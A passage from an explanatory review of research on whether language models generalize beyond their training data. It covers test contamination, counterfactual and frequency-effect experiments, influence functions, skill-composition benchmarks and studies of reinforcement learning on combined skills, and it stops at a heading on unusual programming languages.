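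GSM1k is strong evidence that the leading models were not just repeating memorized answers, but it can't show how much their scores owed to practice at this type of problem. The MuSR experiment showed that training on equivalent questions can raise scores on practised and unpractised questions alike. If a model had practised thousands of problems like James's letters, its scores on GSM8K and GSM1k would rise equally, leaving the gap between them at zero. New questions may also closely resemble older ones. Gavin Leech, in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, points out that at least 3 of the 15 questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had close variants online when students sat the exam.

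Researchers can get further from familiar problems by changing the rules of a task. Wu and colleagues devised 11 such tasks in 2023, including the base-9 sums that gave GPT-4 so much trouble. In others, models had to find guitar chords on an instrument with one or two strings retuned, write code that draws an object upside down, or reason from premises that contradict common sense. As with base 9, a simpler question tested whether the model had understood the change. For the guitar, it had to name the first three notes on each string. GPT-4 and three other models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. So they had some general ability at these tasks, but a good deal of their ability depended on the usual conditions.

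Tests of this kind often change more than how familiar the material is. *MemoReason* (2026), which tests reasoning about documents, points out that some earlier studies compared fictional questions with unrelated factual ones, while others rewrote the passages and so moved the evidence or changed the steps needed to reach the answer. *MemoReason* keeps the task fixed and changes only whether the people and things in a document are familiar.

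*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) applies a matched design to newer models, using pairs of databases, one with the original facts and one with altered facts. A model has to answer from the table even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up an entry. On questions that required it to combine tables or reason further, its score was 10 points lower with altered facts, and on the hardest questions it was 19 points lower. On questions with long chains of reasoning, the score of Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell only from 94.6% to 89.2%. The models could evidently use the new facts, but they made more errors when questions took more steps, perhaps because they reverted to facts from their training. Both are small, cheap models, and larger ones may have smaller gaps.

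Other experiments keep the rules the same and change only the numbers. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the solver is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has 6 sisters, the answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. The number of brothers is irrelevant. The experimenters wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each one to GPT-4 60 times. It was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

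They then asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls it has in total, which has the same answer as the original puzzle. Models that had failed the puzzle did well on these questions, and the large swings mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, understand the family and add one, but they did not reliably recognize that the puzzle called for those steps.

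Models trained to reason at length did better on average, but most of them still had large swings in their scores. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were exceptions, scoring above 70% with only small swings. One variant of the puzzle replaces the siblings with male and female friends and adds a sentence to rule out ambiguity. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, got 58.8% on this variant, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs got 0.3% on the variant, compared with 94.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

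Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that leaked questions hide this weakness. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly all versions of the original Alice puzzle, which was already public, but its score dropped sharply on an unpublished variant with both Alice and Bob. The researchers reproduced the pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on examples of the original. Its score on most versions of the original rose from near zero to nearly perfect, but it still did badly on the variant. Leakage could therefore produce such a pattern, but it is doubtful that it did so for Claude, because the puzzle came out in May 2024 and the model in June, which left little time for the puzzle to get into the training data.

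The swings in accuracy fit the coverage view better than the general-skills view, since a model that had worked out the puzzle's structure should do equally well whether Alice has three sisters or six. But the puzzles are few and very similar, as the experimenters acknowledge, and all the models are from 2025 or before. Two models, o1-preview and o3-mini, were exceptions that had largely overcome the problem, unless the puzzles had leaked to OpenAI.

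### Common and rare numbers

One reason that a change of numbers might matter is that some numbers appear in text much more often than others. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and asked the model to multiply it by numbers from 1 to 50. GPT-J was more than 20 points more accurate when it multiplied 24 than when it multiplied 23, which is rarer. They summed up the effect as

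performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right overall, with a gap of 78 points. It got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. There was almost no gap when it converted decades to years, perhaps because it only had to put a zero on the end.

Frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply. People write 10, 20 and 50 more often than 47, and multiplying by them takes less work. Even 24 has convenient factors, while 23 is prime. This probably explains some of the gap for multiplication. It is harder to explain why a system with a reliable method for two-digit multiplication would fail on so many of the rarer numbers, which still appear in the Pile millions of times.

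In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used ciphers to separate frequency from difficulty more cleanly. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely English sentences and 13% when they were unlikely sequences of words. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and punchlines. Given one message with a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the shift was 12, it got the lengths of the first four words right but answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

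Bayes' rule is one way to understand such errors. A system that is uncertain about the right output should weigh each candidate by

how well it fits the input × how likely it was beforehand

A cipher has only one correct decoding, so how likely the message is as English should make no difference. It can matter, though, if the model decodes the letters unreliably. Suppose the model's decoding favors the right message over a rival by only ten to one, but the rival is a hundred times more likely as English. Combined, the odds favor the rival by ten to one. Pretraining teaches a model which text is likely, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that likelihood would affect its answers even on tasks that have nothing to do with likelihood. They found the same effect when GPT-4 reversed lists of words. It got 97% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one.

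Reasoning reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work with o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. But it did almost as well on rare versions of common tasks as on the common versions. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. The difference returned when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order. The model also used far more tokens on some of the rare tasks, even when it got them right. These results are close to what the graded view predicts, with reasoning making up for unfamiliarity up to a point.

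Frequency effects are still easy to find in 2026, at least in models without post-training. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaced words in grammatical sentences with rarer ones, and every pretrained model tested assigned those sentences a lower probability. Niu and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), found that models were worse at copying rare tokens from earlier in a text, although copying doesn't require knowing what a token means.

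Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, went beyond correlation by training their own models. They measured how well a corpus matches a test by the cross-entropy

−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is the share of the test's words that are the word *w*, *P*(*w*) is its share of the corpus, and the sum runs over all the words in the test. For a test that used just two words equally often, the result would be 2 bits if each word made up a quarter of the corpus and 3 bits if each made up an eighth. A lower number means a better match. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.4 billion weights on different corpora and found that a better match was associated with higher accuracy on all ten tests.

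Next they took a single corpus and kept only the documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven chosen tests. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on equal amounts of text from larger and smaller selections. Accuracy on the chosen tests rose by about 14 points for each one-bit improvement in the match. Accuracy showed no such trend on four other tests, which shared a good deal of vocabulary with the chosen ones.

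Selecting text by vocabulary also selects it by subject, so word frequencies may partly be a proxy for topics. Either way, changing the mix of pretraining text raised scores on the targeted tests without a matching gain on others, as the coverage view would predict. The models were small and chose the most probable of several answers, with no opportunity to reason. The o1 results are two years old but are probably a better guide to how today's assistants respond to unfamiliar words.

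### Tracing answers to documents

All these experiments infer what a model used from how it scored. A more direct approach would be to remove one document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer changes. This would measure the document's exact influence but require one training run per document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

The calculation starts with a question and the model's answer. One works out how a tiny change to each weight would change the loss on that answer, which gives a list of numbers called a gradient. One then computes the gradient of the loss on a training document in the same way. If the two lists point in similar directions, a training step on the document also makes the answer more likely. The estimate is

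influence = *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

where *g* stands for a gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for the fact that the rest of the data holds some weights in place more firmly than others. For a toy model with two weights and no need for this correction, suppose the answer's gradient is (1, 2). A document with gradient (2, 1) has an influence of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and one with gradient (2, −1) has none. For models with billions of weights *H* is far too large to compute, and researchers approximate it.

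In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or a linear equation. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

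The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which got more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, they contained 7.4% of the answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues did find intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

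Material that demonstrates the method did rank highly for mathematics. The slope between two points is (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and one influential document was a JavaScript function that computes it. Documents that gave the procedure, in code or in formulas, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, although the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation.

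Supporters of the general-skills view can point out that the models did not need to see the answers in training. A handful of documents about slopes seems to have been enough for them to learn a procedure that works on any pair of points. Ruis and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and suggest that developers who supply good examples of procedures need not cover every possible case.

The result also fits the coverage view, because the procedure was in the training data. Several documents explained how to calculate a slope, in several notations, and the model applied the formula to new numbers. The correlations also mostly held only within each task. Documents that helped with slopes were generally not the ones that helped with arithmetic, so the result is not evidence of a single skill behind all the mathematics. The one hint of something broader is that code was unusually influential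 for all three kinds of problem. Both sides can accept that the models learn methods as well as answers. They disagree about whether a model can solve a problem when no training document contains the method, which the slope questions don't test.

The estimates are open to question because Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the pretraining data. They acknowledge that the sample may have missed the most influential documents for the mathematical questions if those documents are very rare. They think this unlikely, because the documents that ranked highly were clearly relevant. In a separate check on a smaller training set, they retrained the model without the highest-scoring documents, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

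In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested more strictly whether influence functions can trace a model's knowledge to its source. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so that they knew where the knowledge came from, and then checked whether influence functions found those sentences. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. The method also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rare for language models. We can therefore be fairly confident that the top documents for slope questions explain slopes, since we can read them, but less confident that the models learned the procedure from those documents.

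### What overlap leaves unexplained

Memorized answers can add several points to a model's score on an old public test, and practice on equivalent questions can add perhaps ten more. But memorized answers can't explain the thousands of new GSM1k problems that models solved, or o1-preview's nearly perfect performance at forming acronyms from the second letters of words. Models may have used learned methods for all of these, and it is much harder to search training data for a method than for an answer.

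Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models. They can instead look for signs of memorization in a model's output, such as an unusually high probability for the exact wording of a test, but *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that such signs may be much less informative at the scale of pretraining. Without publishing their data, developers could let outside researchers submit test questions and return the closest matches from each stage of training, with counts, including the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues also want developers to report a related control test next to each headline score, chosen so that the model does well above chance on it. At present, openness puts developers at a disadvantage, since the duplicates in Olmo's data came to light only because its developers had published the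 data, and other companies' data may well contain more.

Disclosure of the training data would show which methods a model had been exposed to. Testing whether it needed that exposure requires training two models that differ only in whether the corpus teaches a given method. Linguists have done this on a small scale. As Sindlinger and colleagues recount, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and the model still learned to accept them, apparently from related constructions. Oba and colleagues (2024) found the opposite with invented words, which models used correctly only after direct examples. Results for Marosi and Antal's chess models, whose training included no examples of check, fell between these two.

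The same experiment on a large model would take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how language models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours for its retraining checks alone. The filter would also have to catch paraphrases, translations and code, which standard filters miss. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a cutoff date, offers an easier test for any method that people invented after that date.

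## Can models combine known skills in ways they have not seen?

The influence-function results suggest that models learn methods as well as answers. If a model can combine its methods freely, the training data need not contain most of the tasks it can do. Suppose it can perform ten operations on a text, such as translating it or sorting its words. There are 100,000 (10⁵) ways to apply five of them in a row, if repeats are allowed. The number of such tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so, as *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out, no system can learn each one from scratch. But a model that can perform the ten operations and has a general way of chaining them could do all 100,000 without training examples of each.

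### Counting combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argued that models should learn to combine skills at about the same scale as they learn the separate skills. The theory assumes that each piece of text requires a few skills drawn at random. Under that assumption, a model that predicts text better also gets better at using skills together, including in combinations that were not in its training data. A model ten times larger should be able to combine roughly twice as many skills.

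Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, built a test around this idea. They listed 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. A program picks *k* skills and a topic at random, and the model must write a passage of at most *k* − 1 sentences that shows all the skills. One example combined dueling with metaphor, everyday physics, self-serving bias and statistical syllogism, which means inferring something about an individual from what is true of most of a group. GPT-4 wrote as a duelist who calls the fight "this dance with steel" and considers victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". He reasons that most famous duelists are nimble, so he must be too, and that only uneven ground could defeat him. GPT-4 used four sentences, one over the limit, but corrected this when asked to check.

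With 100 skills, there are (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520 sets of five. Combining each set with 100 topics makes about 7.5 billion cases, which sounds like too many for a model to have seen. But the count isn't enough by itself. Yu and colleagues used a public corpus called RedPajama to estimate what models train on, and they allowed for up to 50 billion sentences in it. The argument also requires that very few of those sentences show five chosen skills at once. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of cases that the corpus contains is at most

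*s*ᵏ × *t* × *L*

where *s* is how often an average skill occurs, *t* is how often an average topic occurs and *L* is the number of sentences. After dropping the 17 most common skills, Yu and colleagues put *s* at no more than 0.0144 and *t* at no more than 0.0022. The corpus would then contain at most 7% of the five-skill cases and 0.1% of the six-skill cases.

GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. It gave one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The strictest version of the test left out common skills, and an answer earned no point for a skill it mentioned by name. The table shows the percentage of cases with full marks.

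| Skills to combine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, harshest version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |

In the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the five-skill cases. Yu and colleagues estimate that the corpus contained at most 7% of these cases, and conclude that over a third of GPT-4's successes were new combinations. This conclusion is uncertain because the test used at most 100 cases and because skills may not occur independently. For example, a speech that contains a red herring probably also contains a metaphor. They checked independence only for pairs of skills. The argument for five skills fails if five-skill passages are twice as common as they estimated, while for six skills the estimate would have to be about 80 times too low.

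The six-skill result depends more on the grader. GPT-4 had three attempts at each case, and the best one counted. If the grader wrongly gave full marks to 3% of answers, about 9% of cases would pass by mistake (1 − 0.97³), which is as many as passed. Yu and colleagues spot-checked the grades, but they also found that models tend to favor models from their own family when grading. Meta's LLaMA-2, the other grader, favored other LLaMA-2 models. It also gave GPT-4 full marks on 63% of five-skill cases, while GPT-4 gave itself full marks on 36%. People were no more consistent, as five researchers who graded a sample differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

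*Skill-Mix* is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could combine at least a few familiar skills in new ways. But a writer can often show each skill in its own clause, and a weak metaphor doesn't spoil the syllogism after it. In arithmetic or programming, by contrast, a later step usually needs the result of an earlier one.

### Errors that compound

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks whose steps depend on earlier results, including multiplication. They drew each calculation as a graph, with each number as a point and arrows leading to it from the numbers that produced it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. The 7 and 9 give 63, which splits into a final digit of 3 and a carried 6. The 7 and 4 give 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. Larger numbers make the graph wider and deeper. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit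 numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it completes 500 steps 95% of the time. Long calculations therefore require very reliable steps, but the formula doesn't rule out any length.

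Dziri and colleagues also considered errors that a model recovers from. Suppose each step spoils a correct result with probability *ε* and restores a wrong one with probability at most *c*. As the number of steps grows, accuracy settles at or below

*c* ÷ (*c* + *ε*)

If *ε* is 1% and *c* is 0.01%, the ceiling is about 1%. They assumed that *c* was tiny because a calculation that has gone wrong rarely reaches the right answer by luck. A model that rereads its work and finds the mistake has a much higher *c*. If *c* is 9% and *ε* is still 1%, the ceiling is 90%.

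They also claimed, more controversially, that models match fragments of graphs they have seen rather than learning the general procedure at all. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. It also solved a test problem more often when the training data contained large parts of that problem's graph. When models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82% of their correct answers came after a mistake in the working, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the answers.

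The failure on larger numbers is strong evidence against a general procedure in GPT-3. The link with fragments is weaker evidence because it is only a correlation. Frequent fragments may also be easier ones, such as multiplying by 0 or 1, and an unreliable general method would also do better on those.

Newer reasoning models write long solutions and check them, which should raise *c*, but checking can also spoil a correct result. Sun and colleagues gave *OMEGA* problems to four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. As the problems became more complex, the models' accuracy fell from near perfect towards zero. Sun and colleagues report that in about 38% of R1's wrong responses, the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it, and that two or three extra steps could cut accuracy from 80% to nearly zero. Compounding errors alone can't explain so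 steep a fall, because a model that completes 20 equally difficult steps 80% of the time should complete 23 of them 77% of the time. Some models avoided tedious calculations, which may explain part of the fall.

Tools make more difference to multiplication. A model that can run Python only has to write out the multiplication, and the computer does the arithmetic. The model still has to decide which calculations a problem needs and in what order. Part of that work can move into the harness, the software around the model, which can split up a task and pass results from one part to the next. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) argues for giving harnesses this role. To judge what training has taught the model, we need to know whether the weights or the harness combined the skills, though this doesn't matter to someone who just wants a working product.

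### New maps and longer routes

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some streets blocked. A problem can be new because the map is unfamiliar or because the route is longer than any the model has practised, and this task separates the two. Each section of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so a model that can solve short routes has the parts it needs for long ones.

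The models had eight layers and were trained from scratch. The first stage imitated pretraining and used random walks through all the maps, from which the models could learn which points are neighbors. The second stage trained them on shortest routes on a single map of 2,000 points. In the test, each model had to write a complete route as compass directions, with no intermediate reasoning.

On three other maps, the models found the shortest route more than 90% of the time, provided that it was no longer than the routes they had practised. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* compares this to a person who learns to take the shortest paths in New York and can immediately do the same in Paris when given a map. The models' case differs slightly because they were not given maps and had instead learned the layouts from wandering routes in pretraining. But they had never seen a shortest route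 on those three maps, so they had learned a rule that works in more than one place.

Longer routes were much harder. The models succeeded on 77% of routes with 21 to 30 steps and 53% of routes with 31 to 40. To find out why, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves that were within the practised length. For the longest group, the models could solve both halves separately 79.6% of the time. When they could, they still got the whole route right only 58.9% of the time. Adding the 6.1% of cases where the whole route was right although at least one half was not gives

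0.796 × 0.589 + 0.061 = 0.530

If the models had combined the two parts reliably, their accuracy would have been about 80%. So errors in the parts explain less than half of the failures, and the rest occurred because the models failed to combine parts they could solve.

Accuracy on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 and 34 steps made up only about 1% of the training data. Adding far more routes of 22 and 24 steps helped only slightly, and adding routes of 80 steps lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning did not beat the best results from training on examples. Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest route raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell steeply as routes got longer.

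The choice of examples also affected transfer to new maps. With the same small budget, models reached 94% after training on many different trips with one solution each, and 82% after training on fewer trips with up to 32 solutions each. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics when they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on about a thousand worked solutions to a category of word problems called "gain". Its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many different sets of operations as possible, but only to 72% when there were ten solutions per problem. These results support a moderate form of the coverage view, in which training has to cover the parts well but not every arrangement of them.

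### The "mirage" experiment

Training a model on individual skills does not always enable it to combine them in new ways. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on two simple operations. One shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate result, as in chain-of-thought reasoning.

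The models trained on three of the four ordered pairs of these operations and were tested on the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. APPLE should become PPLEA and then PLEAP. The models got everything right on the pairs they had practised. On the new pair, they wrote the reasoning correctly but gave the right final answer only 0.01% of the time. In another version, models trained on one order of the two operations and then had to do them in the reverse order. Their final answers were always right, because the order does not affect the result, but their intermediate step was always wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

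The experiment shows that a model can write convincing steps without using them to reach its answer. But it is a poor test of whether models can learn to combine operations in general. With only three pairs to learn, a model can get every training example right by treating each pair as a separate task, so training doesn't reward it for finding a rule that covers the fourth. The models also learned new combinations quickly when these made up about 1 in 6,700 of the examples in further training, so they probably already had most of what they needed.

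Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it is

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B* × *d*

where *B* is the largest possible loss on one problem and *d* measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 to 1. This is a limit on how badly a model can do, so a large *d* allows failure without predicting it. If no test problem appears in the training data, *d* is 1 however similar the problems are, and the theorem allows a loss of at least 2*B*, which is twice the maximum. The theorem therefore can't distinguish an ordinary new sum from a problem in an unknown field.

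Model size made little difference in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights from scratch and saw the same pattern at every size. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which were already pretrained, showed similar trends after training on the letter tasks. This counts against the idea that a larger model automatically learns the general rule. But all the models were trained on the same narrow set of examples, and a larger model can memorize three pairs at least as easily as a small one.

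### Practising skills separately

In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. For each test, they trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems generated from fixed templates, then measured its accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of problem.

The exploratory tests use more complex versions of the type of problem the model practised. After practising levels 1 and 2, the model usually improved on level 3 as well. On logic puzzles, its accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised levels and reached 83% on harder ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points on familiar problems and 8 on harder ones. On some problems, accuracy did not improve. When the model had to find the greatest common divisor of very large numbers, its accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, whether it had practised levels 1 to 2 or 1 to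 4.

In the compositional tests, the model often became much better at the two skills it practised separately. For instance, its accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose from 13% to 69%. But accuracy on problems that needed both skills typically rose by less than 6 points, though some closely related pairs gained between 7.5 and 15. A few of these results are weak evidence about combining skills, because the model had not mastered the separate skills. For example, its accuracy at matching patterns of letters had risen only from 6% to 16%.

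The transformative tests require a method that the model did not practise. In one, the model learned to solve polynomials by trying likely fractions as roots and factoring. It then had to solve *x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0, which has no such root. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* gives *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in *t*⁵, and both of its solutions give *x* = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on tests of this kind was often still 0%. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from using the old method on problems simple enough for it. Training could also lower accuracy on the unfamiliar problems, as it did for questions about the rank of a matrix, where the model gained 56 points on the familiar kind but fell 30 points from 70% on the unfamiliar kind.

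Sun and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens methods a model already has. Their evidence comes from a thousand problems and a 7-billion-weight model, which is a small test given that leading developers train much larger models on far more varied tasks. The result may also depend on whether models solve problems with mathematics or code. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applied the same three kinds of test to models that solve problems by writing simulation programs. After reinforcement learning, these models could combine skills without having practised the combination. The proposed explanation is that parts of a program fit together easily, whereas two mathematical methods may need a new idea to connect them. On the transformative problems, the programming models also stayed near zero.

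### Practising combinations

If practising skills separately isn't enough, one remedy is to practise combining them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using invented operations on strings of letters that the model could not have seen before. Each skill was working out *f*(*x*), the string that operation *f* produces from *x*. The model first learned the operations one at a time. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, either on single operations or on pairs such as *g*(*f*(*x*)), and was rewarded only for the correct final string.

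Yuan and colleagues found that models that practised single operations through reinforcement learning got very good at them but could not combine them. Models that practised pairs could handle pairs they had never seen and chains of three or more. More surprisingly, this ability carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the single operations. Training on the same data with next-token prediction instead produced none of these effects.

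This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies for a general skill of combining, because the model combined parts it had never practised together. It could also explain the result in *OMEGA*, where the model never practised any combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills was not enough for the combined tasks.

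Later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning helps models combine skills only if they have already seen some examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models worked on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a great deal if the model had earlier seen worked examples of two-problem chains. If it had seen no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem on its own. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan's result.

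*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar effect. On chains of four string operations, a model that went straight to reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first trained on examples of combining skills reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to about 50% with half as much training. Reinforcement learning has little to strengthen when a model hardly ever succeeds. For example, if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average and gets 16 attempts, it fails every time on 98% of such problems and learns nothing from them.

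Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find with enough attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a test in which models with known pretraining data rewrite strings of symbols according to fixed rules. After reinforcement learning, a model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. So the training did more than favor solutions that the pretrained model could already find easily.

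The form of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 8, 2, 3 and 1 make 24 as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), which splits the work into two equal parts. The numbers 2, 3, 10 and 1 make 24 as 2 × (3 + (10 − 1)), where each part sits inside the previous one. Reinforcement learning taught models to handle more numbers than they had practised with and some arrangements they had never seen. They learned balanced expressions, like the first example, earliest and kept having trouble with expressions that nest to the right, like the second. This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the outer steps of a nested expression before it has written the inner ones.

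Training on combinations also helps larger models solve more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. It trained some models on single problems and others on chains of two, then tested all of them on chains of three. The table gives the average percentage correct over eight attempts.

| Model size | Practised single problems | Practised chains of two |
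|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The models that practised only single problems already did much better than expected from the string experiments, probably because their earlier training contained plenty of problems with several parts. Some of the improvement may also come from solving each individual problem more accurately. If errors are independent, going from 40.3% to 69.4% on chains of three requires accuracy on each problem to rise from about 74% to 89%. Scores on ordinary mathematics tests rose too, so the table probably overstates how much the models learned about combining skills.

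### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models thousands of times smaller than leading commercial ones, or fine-tuned slightly larger models on narrow data, so their failures are weak evidence of what leading models can't do. Tong's models had no chance to reason before answering, and Zhao's had only three combinations to learn from. Leading models are trained on countless proofs, programs and recipes in which each step builds on the last, and on many long tasks through reinforcement learning. Research mathematics is one place to look for cases where such models combine known methods in new ways.

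The successes are more informative, because if an eight-layer model can apply a rule to a new map, the ability doesn't require enormous size. Models also needed a few examples of combining skills in all three kinds of task (routes, strings and algebra), which makes this need more likely to be a general feature of how these models learn. A leading model may already have seen such examples for most kinds of task that people give it. It would then seem to combine skills freely in everyday use but could still fail on an unfamiliar kind of combination.

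An experiment could test this with a large open model whose training data are public. Researchers would invent 40 operations and teach the model each one separately until it was right 99% of the time. Different copies of the model would then practise 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 of the 1,600 ordered pairs of operations. Each copy would take a test on the remaining pairs and on chains of up to eight operations, with and without written reasoning. A model that combines perfectly should get 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the eight-step chains right, so a much lower score would show a failure to combine and not just errors in individual operations.

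The researchers would repeat this with models of several sizes trained on the same data. If larger models needed fewer practice pairs, and the largest needed none, the failures of small models would have little bearing on frontier models. Developers would have to supply examples of each new kind of combination, even for the largest models, if the number of pairs needed stayed about the same across sizes. Developers of commercial models could run the same test and publish the scores without revealing their data.

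## Can models work in languages that are rare or absent in their training data?

A programming language is a small set of operations with rules for combining them. A model that has learned to program, and not just to write Python, should therefore be able to learn a new language from its manual, as a professional programmer can. Two studies from 2026 tested this with the same problems in the same unusual languages. In the March study, no model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of the languages. In the June study, one of the same models solved almost all of them after the experimenters gave it a computer to work on.

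### Eighty problems in five odd languages

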